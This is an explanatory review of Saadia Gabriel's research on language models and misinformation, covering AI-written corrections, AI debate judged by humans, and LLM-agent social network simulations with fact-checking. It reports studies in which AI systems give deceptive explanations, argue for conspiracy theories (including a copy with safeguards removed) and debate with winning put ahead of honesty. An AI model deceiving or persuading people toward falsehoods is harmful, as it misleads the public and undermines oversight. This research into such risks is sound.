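# Saadia Gabriel's research on AI, misinformation and simulated social networks

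## Who Saadia Gabriel is and what her misinformation research asks

Saadia Gabriel is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where she founded the Misinformation, AI and Responsible Society (MARS) Lab. She studies how false claims spread online and whether AI can help people recognise them. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. Much of her work on it uses large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of text to write and answer questions in ordinary language.

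Gabriel finished her doctorate at the University of Washington in 2023. According to an older homepage of hers, her advisers were Yejin Choi, who works on common sense in language models, and Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher. She then held postdoctoral posts at MIT and New York University, and moved to UCLA in July 2024. Her faculty page at UCLA's Samueli engineering school describes her research interest as "Measuring factuality and intent of human-written language". Several of her early papers dealt with hate speech and social bias, where a sentence can do harm through what it implies even if it states nothing false. She later studied implication in news as well.

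In 2026 Gabriel gave two talks with nearly the same abstract, one in the seminar series of the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute (SRI) and one in April at the University of Southern California (USC CAIS's *Saadia Gabriel Seminar*). Both abstracts describe a "growing disconnect between scalability and safety in LLMs". LLMs are already used to help decide what people see on social media and to provide mental health support, and Gabriel asks what happens to those people when the models fail. She proposes a "community-grounded" approach but doesn't define the term in either abstract. Her examples are moderation that takes in the views of the communities concerned and mental health chatbots that fit patients' perspectives as well as clinical guidance, which suggests that she means building in the judgement of the people a system affects. The Toronto talk also covered the limits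 of using AI agents to replicate human evaluation. That caution applies to her own work too, since one of her main studies uses LLMs in place of people.

### Misinfo Reaction Frames

Gabriel's misinformation research starts with *Misinfo Reaction Frames* (Gabriel, Hallinan and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at a leading language-technology conference in 2022. Most earlier systems sorted headlines into true and false. Gabriel and colleagues wanted to model the reader as well, because someone who distrusts the government may share a conspiracy headline while half suspecting it is false.

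A "reaction frame" has six parts:

- what readers think the writer is implying
- how they would feel
- what they would do
- how likely the article is to be read or shared, from 1 to 5
- whether the headline looks real to them
- whether it is real

Paid workers supplied the reactions for 25,164 headlines, nearly all about Covid-19 or climate change. One headline reported that Thai police had arrested a cat for breaking curfew. A human reader took the writer to mean that governments are "ludicrous and obtuse". Gabriel and colleagues trained two language models on this data, and one produced "lockdowns are enforced in thailand" while the other produced "animals can be dangerous". Both models correctly marked the story as false but missed the implied criticism of governments.

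Her later work follows from a small experiment on trust, in which workers rated how trustworthy a headline looked, read a model's one-sentence guess at what the writer was implying, and rated the headline again. With one model, the ratings moved in the right direction more often than not, but the changes correlated only weakly with the true labels (0.24, which is statistically significant but accounts for about 6% of the variation). With the other two models the correlation was roughly zero, although raters had given one of them the highest marks for quality. For most of the models, trust fell for real and false headlines alike. So the claim that such explanations raise trust in real news and lower it in misinformation rests on one model out of three, and on raters who had already passed a test of telling the two apart. Explanations that also lower trust in real news are a poor correction,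 so it is worth checking the later studies for the same problem.

The models were also poor at predicting spread. On an accuracy score where 100 is perfect, the best model scored about 31 at predicting how likely people were to read or share an article, while the best system for telling real news from false scored 85. The models were also only predicting workers' guesses about sharing, and nobody had measured actual sharing.

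### Two questions, and what AI does in each study

Gabriel's later research asks what makes a person correct a false belief, and how false claims move through a network of people. An earlier paper, *Generative AI in the Era of "Alternative Facts"* (Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), sets out part of the reasoning. Many efforts against misinformation assume that people believe false things because they lack facts, and so try to supply them. Gabriel and her colleagues argue that platforms struggle to do this at scale, and that users tend to favour information that fits their existing beliefs. The researchers saw promise in generative AI because it might help with both problems.

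AI plays a different role in each study. In *MisinfoEval* (2024), an LLM writes corrections for people to read, and the false news comes from an existing collection. In the 2025 debate study, AI systems argue opposite sides of a contested claim before human judges, so AI does argue for falsehoods there. In *MOSAIC* (2025), a simulation by Liu, Le and colleagues, LLMs act as the users of an invented social network and a separate LLM acts as the professional fact-checker, while the false stories again come from an existing database. Liu and colleagues open with the worry that covert influence operations are using AI to generate content for social media. None of the three studies measures how AI-written fake news fares among real users.

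### How false news spreads among people

Any simulation of this kind needs a human pattern to match, usually the one in *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). The study covers about 126,000 Twitter "cascades" from 2006 to 2017, each an unbroken chain of retweets from one original tweet. About 3 million people took part. Six fact-checking organisations had ruled on the stories, and their verdicts agreed at least 95% of the time.

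Vosoughi and colleagues found that false news spread further and faster than the truth. The truth took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. It rarely reached more than 1,000, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. People who spread false news had fewer followers on average, so popular accounts do not explain the gap. After accounting for such differences, falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted. The gap also remained when the researchers removed automated accounts. Their best guess is that false news spread more because it was more novel. False stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days and drew more surprise and disgust in the replies, but the researchers do not claim that novelty caused the retweets.

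Vosoughi and colleagues also found that false cascades were deeper and more branching. But those differences disappeared when other researchers later compared cascades of equal size in the same data, as Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) recount in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. False news seems to travel in much the same way as true news, except that each person who sees it is more likely to pass it on. A simulation therefore mainly needs to have its users share false posts more readily than true ones.

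The result also depends on which posts are counted. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, looked at 15,256 tweets that ordinary users had chosen to check. Tweets that users judged misleading got about 37% fewer retweets than those they judged not misleading. But only 872 tweets were in the second group, and they were probably unusual, since people may have little reason to write a note defending a true tweet unless it is already prominent. To address part of this problem, Vosoughi and colleagues had students check a further 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined, and got nearly identical results. Their finding looks solid for rumours on Twitter in those years, but it doesn't necessarily apply to all false content.

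### Why researchers simulate social networks

Outsiders mostly can't experiment on a real platform to find out what slows false news, and even the platform's owner has trouble measuring the full effect. X (formerly Twitter) tested its fact-checking notes by showing them to some users and hiding them from others, and found that the notes cut individual decisions to like or repost misinformation by 25 to 34%. But the two groups are connected. If one person declines to share a post, people in the other group may never see it, so comparing the groups does not give the effect on the whole network.

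That effect can be far larger than the individual one. If each person who shares a post leads an average of 1.2 others to share it, the number of sharers keeps growing. If everyone were a quarter less likely to share, that average would fall to 0.9, and the chain would die out after about ten sharers on average.

Surveys miss this too, because people answer them one at a time. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason to use simulation, and add that a simulated network lets researchers rerun the same situation with one thing changed. The older tool is the agent-based model, a program in which many simulated individuals each follow a simple rule. In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, residents move house when too few of their neighbours resemble them, and the town becomes segregated even if nobody wanted that. Fixed rules work well enough for that problem but badly for misinformation,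 because a rule like "share one post in ten" doesn't depend on what the post says. To study the effect of a warning label, the modeller has to choose a number for that effect, and the number largely determines the result.

An LLM agent replaces the rule with a language model. The researcher gives the model a persona (a written description of a person's age, politics, hobbies and so on), shows it a post, and has it choose whether to like, share, comment or move on. The wording of the post, or of a correction, can now affect the choice.

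Much of this work builds on *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which put 25 such agents in a small video-game town. Each agent had a record of its experiences in plain English. Before each action, the program retrieved the most recent, important and relevant entries. From time to time it had the model draw general conclusions from the record, which it used to plan the agent's day. Park and colleagues told one agent that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and five of the 12 agents her invitation had reached came. The researchers confirmed that the news had passed from agent to agent by tracing every report of the party to a stored conversation.

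The information spread through the network without anyone writing a rule for it, which is what a misinformation researcher wants. But Park and colleagues tested whether the agents were believable, by asking 100 people to rank the agents' interview answers, and believable agents may still behave differently from a real population. They also found the agents too nice. The party's host rarely turned down a suggestion, even when it didn't suit her, and they suspected this came from the extra training that makes commercial models follow instructions. Real users quarrel and post things to annoy each other. If training removes that behavior, a simulated network will be more civil than a real one.

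### How platforms check facts

Platforms check posts in two main ways, and MOSAIC simulates both. In third-party fact-checking, professional organisations investigate claims and the platform attaches warning labels to the relevant posts. This is slow and costly, and some people distrust the fact-checkers. In community fact-checking, users write short notes on doubtful posts and rate each other's notes. Twitter began a pilot of this system in January 2021 and later renamed it Community Notes. Its algorithm estimates each rater's outlook from their past ratings and publishes a note only if enough people with differing outlooks rate it helpful.

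Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts on X for which someone had proposed a note. Only 17% of them ever got one. Compared with similar posts that had no note, these posts got 46% fewer reposts after the note appeared. Over the whole life of a post, the reduction was only about 12%, because much of the sharing had happened before the note was added.

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and adopt user-written notes like X's (Associated Press, *Meta says it will follow X, replace fact-checking with community notes*, 2025). After a year and a half the programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and about 50,000 published notes, or roughly one note for every 28 contributors (Mündges, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, 2026).

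Whether this means more or less fact-checking depends on the measure. Meta says it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old US programme. But in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% for X. Meta's claim and this finding can both be true, since users are evidently writing notes about different things than professionals would choose, though AFP is a single fact-checker and Meta's programme is young.

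The US midterms of November 2026 gave some idea of those other things. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from the month before the vote. About a quarter concerned US politics, and some corrected false posts by politicians, which Meta had not allowed its professional partners to flag. Many others offered opinion or unnecessary context.

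In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, aiming to end professional fact-checking there too. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes can't replace professional fact-checking because they often rely on it, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). (The report comes from AFP, which Meta pays for fact-checking in the region.) The board wants Meta to use both methods together, and Liu and colleagues also test this combination on their simulated users.

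## Can AI help people recognise false claims?

Gabriel's largest test of AI-written corrections, *MisinfoEval* (Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), used a mock social media feed. Each participant saw five posts, drawn at random from 188 true and 185 false headlines.

Participants could like, share or flag each post, and had to do at least one of these for three of the five posts. They could also click "Find out more", which opened a box with a true-or-false label and, in most versions, a reason to accept it. The researchers recorded how accurately people judged the headlines before and after seeing the box. They recruited 9,262 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and kept the 4,950 who passed checks for attention and spam.

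One of the false headlines was "Special Forces Arrest Deep State Dr. Anthony Fauci", about the official who became the public face of the US response to Covid-19. In the first phase, each participant got one of five kinds of box. For this headline they were:

- **Label only:** the claim is false.
- **AI source:** an AI model trained on web data refuted the claim.
- **Human source:** non-partisan fact-checkers refuted the claim.
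- **Reaction frame:** the claim is false, and the headline is trying to manipulate readers by implying that the government is corrupt. (An older model, GPT-2, filled in this template, which comes from Gabriel's earlier Misinfo Reaction Frames.)
- **GPT-4 explanation:** up to 100 words by OpenAI's GPT-4, which denied the arrest and described Fauci's actual job.

Whatever source the box named, the label was always the correct answer.

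| Box | Accuracy, before → after | False posts shared | False posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 55.0% → 79.3% | 5.1% → 4.2% | 4.4% → 21.4% |
| AI source | 51.9% → 91.0% | 9.6% → 17.0% | 2.8% → 29.0% |
| Human source | 55.8% → 90.0% | 2.4% → 5.6% | 5.3% → 4.2% |
| Reaction frame | 55.1% → 95.8% | 4.6% → 0.0% | 3.8% → 1.0% |
| GPT-4 explanation | 52.2% → 93.9% | 3.7% → 7.3% | 3.1% → 38.2% |

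People started out only slightly better than chance, and GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy by almost 42 percentage points, compared with 24 for the label alone. But people who saw the AI source line, which contains no information about the claim, still reached 91.0% accuracy. Those who saw GPT-4's explanations scored only about three points higher.

This suggests that people were mostly accepting the label. Anyone who copied it would have scored 100%, so the gain largely measures trust in the label. The quality of GPT-4's explanations also suggests this. Gabriel and colleagues checked all 373 explanations with the help of a student from outside the team and found faulty reasoning in 24% of them, even though GPT-4 had been told the right answer. Only about 6% of readers' final answers were wrong. If readers saw the headlines about equally often, at least three quarters of the answers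 that followed a faulty explanation were still correct.

In Gabriel's earlier work, explanations tended to lower trust in real news as well as false news. The results here are better on that problem. About half the headlines were true, so nobody could reach 94% by disbelieving everything. The figures leave out people who never opened the box, and on a real platform that could be most users.

### Why sharing rose

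People who had read GPT-4's explanations flagged far more false posts, but they also shared about twice as many. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that some shared posts to check the story with people they trust. That would explain why flagging and sharing rose together in the GPT-4 and AI source groups. It fits the human source group less well, because sharing more than doubled there while flagging fell slightly.

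The rules of the experiment may have contributed. Participants had to like, share or flag three of the five posts they saw. About half would have seen three or more false posts, so they had to react to at least one of them. The feed also had no followers, so shared posts reached nobody.

### When the AI gets the label wrong

A real fact-checking system would not always give the right answer. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, used ChatGPT to judge political headlines. It labelled 90% of the false ones as false. But its verdict was uncertain for 65% of the true ones, and it labelled another 20% false, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reused the data. Its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false, although fact-checks by humans did. People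 believed true headlines less when ChatGPT labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

That experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports on tests of popular chatbots that the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracies, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

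Well-known falsehoods are also easier for AI to debunk than new ones. In MisinfoEval, 79% of GPT-4's explanations relied on remembered facts about news events, which the model could have learned from published fact-checks. When a rumour started this morning, the model has no fact-check to draw on, and searching the web won't help much until somebody has investigated the claim.

### Personalised corrections

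In the second phase, Gabriel and colleagues had GPT-4 write for a particular kind of reader. One version of the Fauci correction was for a young, white, conservative man with little education. It explained that people often use terms like "Deep State" without proof, and included the line "Don't believe everything you read on the internet, mate."

Platforms often lack such details about their users, so for the helpfulness test the researchers inferred them by asking participants questions from national opinion surveys and picking the demographic group most likely to give the same answers. The guesses were rough, and no explanation matched more than 60% of its reader's traits. The researchers counted 40% as a match. On a four-point scale of helpfulness, readers rated matched explanations 2.90, generic ones 2.71 and mismatched ones 2.61.

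In a separate test with 157 people, accuracy was 85.9% for those given matched explanations and 76.7% for a comparison group. The paper's results section calls the comparison explanations "non-personalized", while its introduction calls them "misaligned". The introduction fits the appendix, which shows that all 157 people read personalised text. The comparison group therefore read explanations meant for somebody else, so the test doesn't show that personalised explanations beat generic ones. In the first phase, readers of generic explanations scored 93.9%, higher than either group, though they were different people judging a different set of claims.

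Every text in the accuracy test addressed a young, white, conservative man, either educated or uneducated. Matched readers were therefore more likely to be young, white, conservative or male, and some of the nine-point gap may come from those traits rather than from the matching.

Later evidence also gives little support for personalising. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had an AI discuss election fraud with 1,802 Republicans who believed in it. The conversations reduced belief more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong, so the content did matter here. But tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information to the claim they had made.

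Personalisation also changed GPT-4's style in ways that look like stereotyping. Gabriel and colleagues started from a description of a white, conservative, uneducated man and changed one trait at a time. The explanations GPT-4 wrote for him averaged 78.0 on an automatic formality score. Making him Black lowered the score to 71.4, and making him educated raised it to 96.5. Making him liberal left it almost unchanged at 77.8, although the researchers mainly hoped personalisation would overcome political bias. They call the shift by race a sign of "potentially discriminatory assumptions" in the model. They also warn that "fake news" campaigns could use the same ability to target particular groups or even individuals.

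### When the AI explains why a lie is true

GPT-3, a much weaker model than GPT-4, could already mislead people in this way. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read feedback from an AI and then revise their ratings. About half the feedback was deceptive. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, the US reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". In its deceptive explanation, the AI said the headline was true and described a nationwide bus tour.

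A wrong label with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The label therefore accounted for about 70% of the total harm, and it also seems to account for most of the benefit in MisinfoEval. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not reliably less affected. Explanations that didn't logically support their conclusion were less convincing on false headlines.

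Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned that comparison, and part of the difference may be that people already leaned towards the right answer, so honest explanations had less to correct.

A more recent study found that an LLM was about as effective at promoting conspiracy theories as at countering them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk to an LLM about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When told to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0. The newer GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote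 a conspiracy.

Those safeguards depend on who runs the model. Someone who wants to mislead people won't add the instruction, and Costello and colleagues got much the same increase in belief from a copy of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. But when a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

### Warning people before they see a rumour

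A correction can also come before people see the false claim, an approach researchers call pre-bunking. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested it on 4,293 registered US voters in August 2024 in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*. The team, mostly from Caltech and Washington University in St. Louis, published the final version in 2026.

Each voter was assigned one of five election rumours, such as one about hacked election systems. Some read a short rebuttal by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, and the rest read an unrelated article about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart. This is a harder test than MisinfoEval, where nobody argued for the false claim after the correction.

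On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 without the rebuttal and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 with it. So the AI's article mostly stopped the Breitbart article from increasing belief in the rumour, but did little to change what people already believed. The benefit was smaller a week later but still significant, and it held across party lines.

The rebuttal also reduced a fall in people's confidence that the national vote count would be accurate, but that benefit was no longer significant after a week. Caltech's press release, *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, conflates the two results, describing the effect on confidence as still measurable a week later.

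The practical attraction of AI-written articles is speed. In *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, Savat (2026) reports that once experts had refined the instructions, AI-written articles did no worse than those that got further human review. This comparison is weak because humans reviewed only the article on voter fraud, so the researchers were comparing one rumour with four others, and the rumours differed a good deal in how persuasive they were. The AI also needed reliable facts, which came from a web page of the US government's cybersecurity agency that is no longer online.

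### Two AIs arguing before a human judge

In most of these experiments, someone has already decided which side the AI should take. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), with Gabriel as last author, studied what happens when people can't tell whether the AI is right. They used a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs argue opposite sides, and a person decides which is right. The hope is that a lie is hard to maintain when an opponent can expose it.

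The researchers used 121 claims about Covid-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. They surveyed 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question both. In the comparison condition, a single GPT-4o "consultant" argued for a side chosen at random, so it defended the wrong side about half the time. The AIs could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and their instructions put winning ahead of "absolute honesty". Each condition had 448 sessions.

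| Judges | Debate, accuracy before → after | Single consultant, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report the greatest benefit for mainstream judges, whose final scores were 15.2 points higher with debate than with the consultant. Debate raised both groups' scores by about seven points, and the gap is large because mainstream judges did badly with the consultant. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% still had it at the end. For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

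Debate does well in this study partly because it is compared with a single AI consultant that is wrong half the time. The study's session counts imply that judges were correct about 84% of the time with a truthful consultant and 37% with a false one. If judges responded the same way to a more reliable consultant, they would match debate's 70.1% accuracy once the consultant was right about 70% of the time, and exceed it above that. So debate makes most sense for questions on which the AI is unreliable or might have a reason to deceive.

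Debate also improved the judges' sense of how sure to be. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering "50%" earns 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while the consultant worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Even after a debate, the judges scored only slightly better than if they had always answered "50%". When the researchers weighted confidence by whether the answer was right, debate moved it about 15 points towards the truth in both groups. The consultant moved it 6.9 points towards the truth among sceptics (not significant) and 12.6 points away from it among mainstream judges.

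The comparison is weaker because the two sets of judges differed. The debates came second and used 51 of the original 68 judges, chosen for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. These judges had also already practised with a consultant that was often wrong. Their accuracy before the debates was close to the full group's, but more careful people may still gain more from any discussion.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided the practice problem by having each person judge only one debate, on an unfamiliar topic in science or technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a single consultant again did not improve it. This supports the direction of the earlier result, although 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers.

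### AI judges with personas

Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with GPT-4o. When they gave it personas based on the real participants' age, politics, education, Covid-19 beliefs and other traits, it judged 78.5% of debates correctly if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Without a persona it scored 69.8%, about the same as the humans' 70.1%. The researchers see this as a sign that AI judges with personas could help supervise other AI systems.

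In newer work, Carro and colleagues found that in most settings debate didn't help AI judges the way it had helped people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

Personas made GPT-4o a more accurate judge, but they may also have made it a worse imitation of the people they described. In debates, AI judges with personas agreed with their human counterparts 66.1% of the time, slightly less than the 67.9% for AI judges without them. Two judges who were right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would agree about 61% of the time, so there is little sign that the personas made GPT-4o reason like the people described.

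## What MOSAIC found about false news and fact-checking, and its use for policy

Liu and colleagues used MOSAIC to compare four ways of handling false news on a simulated network. Each run began with 50 LLM agents and lasted 40 time steps. The agents read posts and could like, share, comment on or flag them. About one post in ten was false and came from a database kept by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. The four conditions were:

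- no fact-checking
- community fact-checking, with the agents writing and rating the notes
- third-party fact-checking, in which a separate LLM reviews selected posts and removes those it judges false with a confidence of at least 0.9
- hybrid fact-checking, which combines the two and lets the LLM remove posts at a confidence of 0.7

The LLM assigns the confidence score to its own verdict. Verdicts scored 0.9 aren't necessarily right nine times out of ten, so the threshold mostly controls how readily the LLM removes posts.

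Liu and colleagues ran the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### False news did not outrun the truth

Vosoughi and colleagues found that people on Twitter were more likely to retweet false news than true news. MOSAIC's agents did not show this preference. Without fact-checking, false posts drew 3.4% of all engagement in the GPT-4o run, 3.3% in the Claude run and 2.3% in the DeepSeek run. (These shares, and those below, are calculated from the engagement totals in the paper.) If a tenth of all posts were false, the average false post got between a fifth and a third as much engagement as the average true one.

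Liu and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that safety training may have taught the models not to spread falsehoods, and that the models may also avoid claims they are unsure of. Either would make the agents more careful than many real users. The result is more striking because agents in the runs without fact-checking were invited to share "surprising or novel" news, and Vosoughi and colleagues' best guess was that false news spreads because it is novel.

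But the choice of articles may also have affected the result. Liu and colleagues favoured non-political topics when they chose the true articles. If the false ones were more political, the agents may have been avoiding political stories rather than false ones. Using true and false stories on the same topics would separate the two explanations.

LLM agents don't always preserve the facts, though. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite ten news articles in chains of 30 agents, with each agent rewriting the previous agent's version. The study used 21 personas, including a young parent, a conservative religious leader and a medical expert. After each rewrite, an automated auditor checked how many of ten facts from the original article it could still recover.

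In 66 of the 210 chains that used a single persona throughout, the average version had lost more than three of the ten facts, a level Maurya and colleagues call "propaganda". When they mixed the personas at random, 179 of 210 chains reached that level, including all 42 that carried one of the two political articles. In the single-persona chains, however, the crime story lost the most facts, 4.2 on average, while one of the political stories lost 2.9.

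Mixing personas probably did so much damage because later agents rarely restore lost facts. A chain of medical experts can keep an article accurate for 30 rewrites, but a mixed chain soon reaches a persona that distorts the article, and the agents after it never see the original.

"Propaganda" is a misleading name for this measure because the auditor counts a fact as lost if the rewrite leaves it out, so a short, accurate summary could score as badly as a false one. Maurya and colleagues' agents also had to pass on every article, whereas MOSAIC's agents could ignore a post. The two results are therefore compatible, because an LLM may be reluctant to share a false story and still garble a true one when told to retell it.

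In *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025), groups of four agents with Democrat or Republican personas discussed whether political news items were true. Groups that shared a party tended to reinforce misinformation. So the caution in MOSAIC may depend on the task and on how strongly the persona pushes the model towards one side.

### Did fact-checking reduce misinformation?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of fact-checking "not only mitigate the spread of non-factual content but also increase user engagement". If so, platforms would benefit, because they earn money from engagement. The totals in the paper only partly support the claim that fact-checking reduces the spread of non-factual content.

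| Model | False posts' share of engagement, no checking | Same, hybrid checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3% | 0.07% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.3% | 2.9% |

Hybrid checking nearly eliminated engagement with false posts in the Claude run. It made no difference to their share of engagement in the GPT-4o run, and their share was slightly larger with it in the DeepSeek run. Community checking was more consistent, lowering the share for all three models.

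In absolute numbers, false posts got more engagement in most of the runs with fact-checking than they had without it, because total engagement rose. Their share of engagement is the better measure of harm if posts compete for a fixed amount of attention, but if each person who sees a false claim may come to believe it, a busier network with the same share of falsehood does more harm.

Another weakness of the comparison is that only the agents in the unchecked runs were invited to share surprising or novel news. False stories are often more surprising than true ones, so this wording could have raised the proportion of false stories shared in those runs and made fact-checking look more effective than it was. Repeating the experiment with the same wording in every run would show whether it did.

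### How many false posts the fact-checker caught

Accuracy is a poor way to judge a fact-checker when most posts are true. If one post in ten is false, a checker that never flags anything is right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore use precision, the share of flagged posts that are false, and recall, the share of false posts that are flagged.

Claude's hybrid run shows how they work. The checker caught 34 of 42 false posts, a recall of 81%, and removed no true ones, a precision of 100%. The F1 score combines the two:

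F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.81 / 1.81 ≈ 89.5%

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A checker that removed every post would have perfect recall, but if one post in ten were false, its precision would be 10% and its F1 only 18%.

With third-party checking alone, Claude scored zero on both precision and recall. The hybrid condition did better, but Liu and colleagues had both added users' notes and lowered the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.7, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. If Claude often judged false posts to be false with a confidence of 0.8, the lower threshold alone could account for much of the improvement. Running third-party checking alone at a threshold of 0.7 would separate the two effects.

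The recall figures may also overstate how well the LLM catches false posts. The fractions in the paper suggest that, for third-party checking, recall counts only the false posts that the LLM reviewed. If so, a false post that it never reviewed doesn't count as a miss, even though choosing which posts to review is a large part of a platform's fact-checking work.

LLM fact-checkers also miss many misleading posts on real platforms. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, Glauser (2026) describes a study of Perplexity and Grok, two AI tools that people use to check posts on X. They mostly agreed with Community Notes, but they rated as true 21 to 28% of the posts that the notes marked as misleading.

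### Why engagement rose

Engagement also rose in the run where Claude's third-party checker scored zero, meaning it correctly removed no false posts. The rise must therefore have come from something other than cleaner content, such as the different instructions or chance.

Some of these differences could well be due to chance, because Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs and no error bars. In a network that starts with 50 agents, one post that catches on early can collect a large part of the engagement. The change from 2.3% to 2.9% in the DeepSeek runs could easily be noise, and so could some of the results that favour fact-checking. The fall from 3.3% to 0.07% in the Claude runs is harder to attribute to chance, because the fact-checker in those runs did remove false posts.

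Some evidence from a real platform also links a drop in harmful content to less activity. In a Nigerian study reported by Glauser, Twitter users who saw celebrities' recorded messages against ethnic hatred shared less hateful content, but also tended to spend less time on the site. The study concerned hate speech rather than misinformation, and the celebrities were persuading people rather than removing posts. Still, a platform that expected fact-checking to pay for itself would need better evidence than MOSAIC provides.

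### The case for testing rules in simulation

Liu and colleagues propose using simulations to test moderation rules before a platform applies them to real people. They begin by arguing that surveys and experiments on real platforms have limits. This is true, although platforms themselves can run very large trials. Glauser describes one on Facebook in which advertisements reminded 33 million users to think about accuracy. Among people who had shared misinformation before, the reminders cut further sharing by 2.6%.

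A simulation would have to be very precise to detect a 2.6% cut, which would lower the false share in Claude's unchecked run from 3.3% to 3.2%. Single runs with 50 initial agents can detect only much larger effects. Real interventions often have small effects, though, and on a network of Facebook's size even a 2.6% cut could be worthwhile.

Simulation also lets researchers change one thing at a time, but MOSAIC doesn't make full use of this advantage, since the instructions and the confidence threshold changed along with the kind of fact-checking. Both faults are easy to fix, and other researchers could do so because the code is open.

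The argument also depends on simulated users reacting to moderation roughly as people do. But MOSAIC's agents did not show people's attraction to false news. A moderation rule that works on simulated users who already avoid falsehoods may therefore fail on people who enjoy them.

In MOSAIC, the ranking of the fact-checking rules changed with the language model. This matters for policy because a simulation with inaccurate numbers could still help a platform choose a rule if its ranking were right. Measured by false posts' share of engagement, hybrid checking was the best rule with Claude but worse than no checking with DeepSeek, and nobody knows which of the two models better represents the public. Only the benefit of community checking held for all three models, which makes it the most promising result to test on people.

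### Comparing simulations with real community notes

Field studies of X already offer such a test. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, notes lost most of their effect because they arrived late. To predict the effect of a notes system, a simulation has to reproduce this delay accurately, so its designers have to decide how many hours each time step represents.

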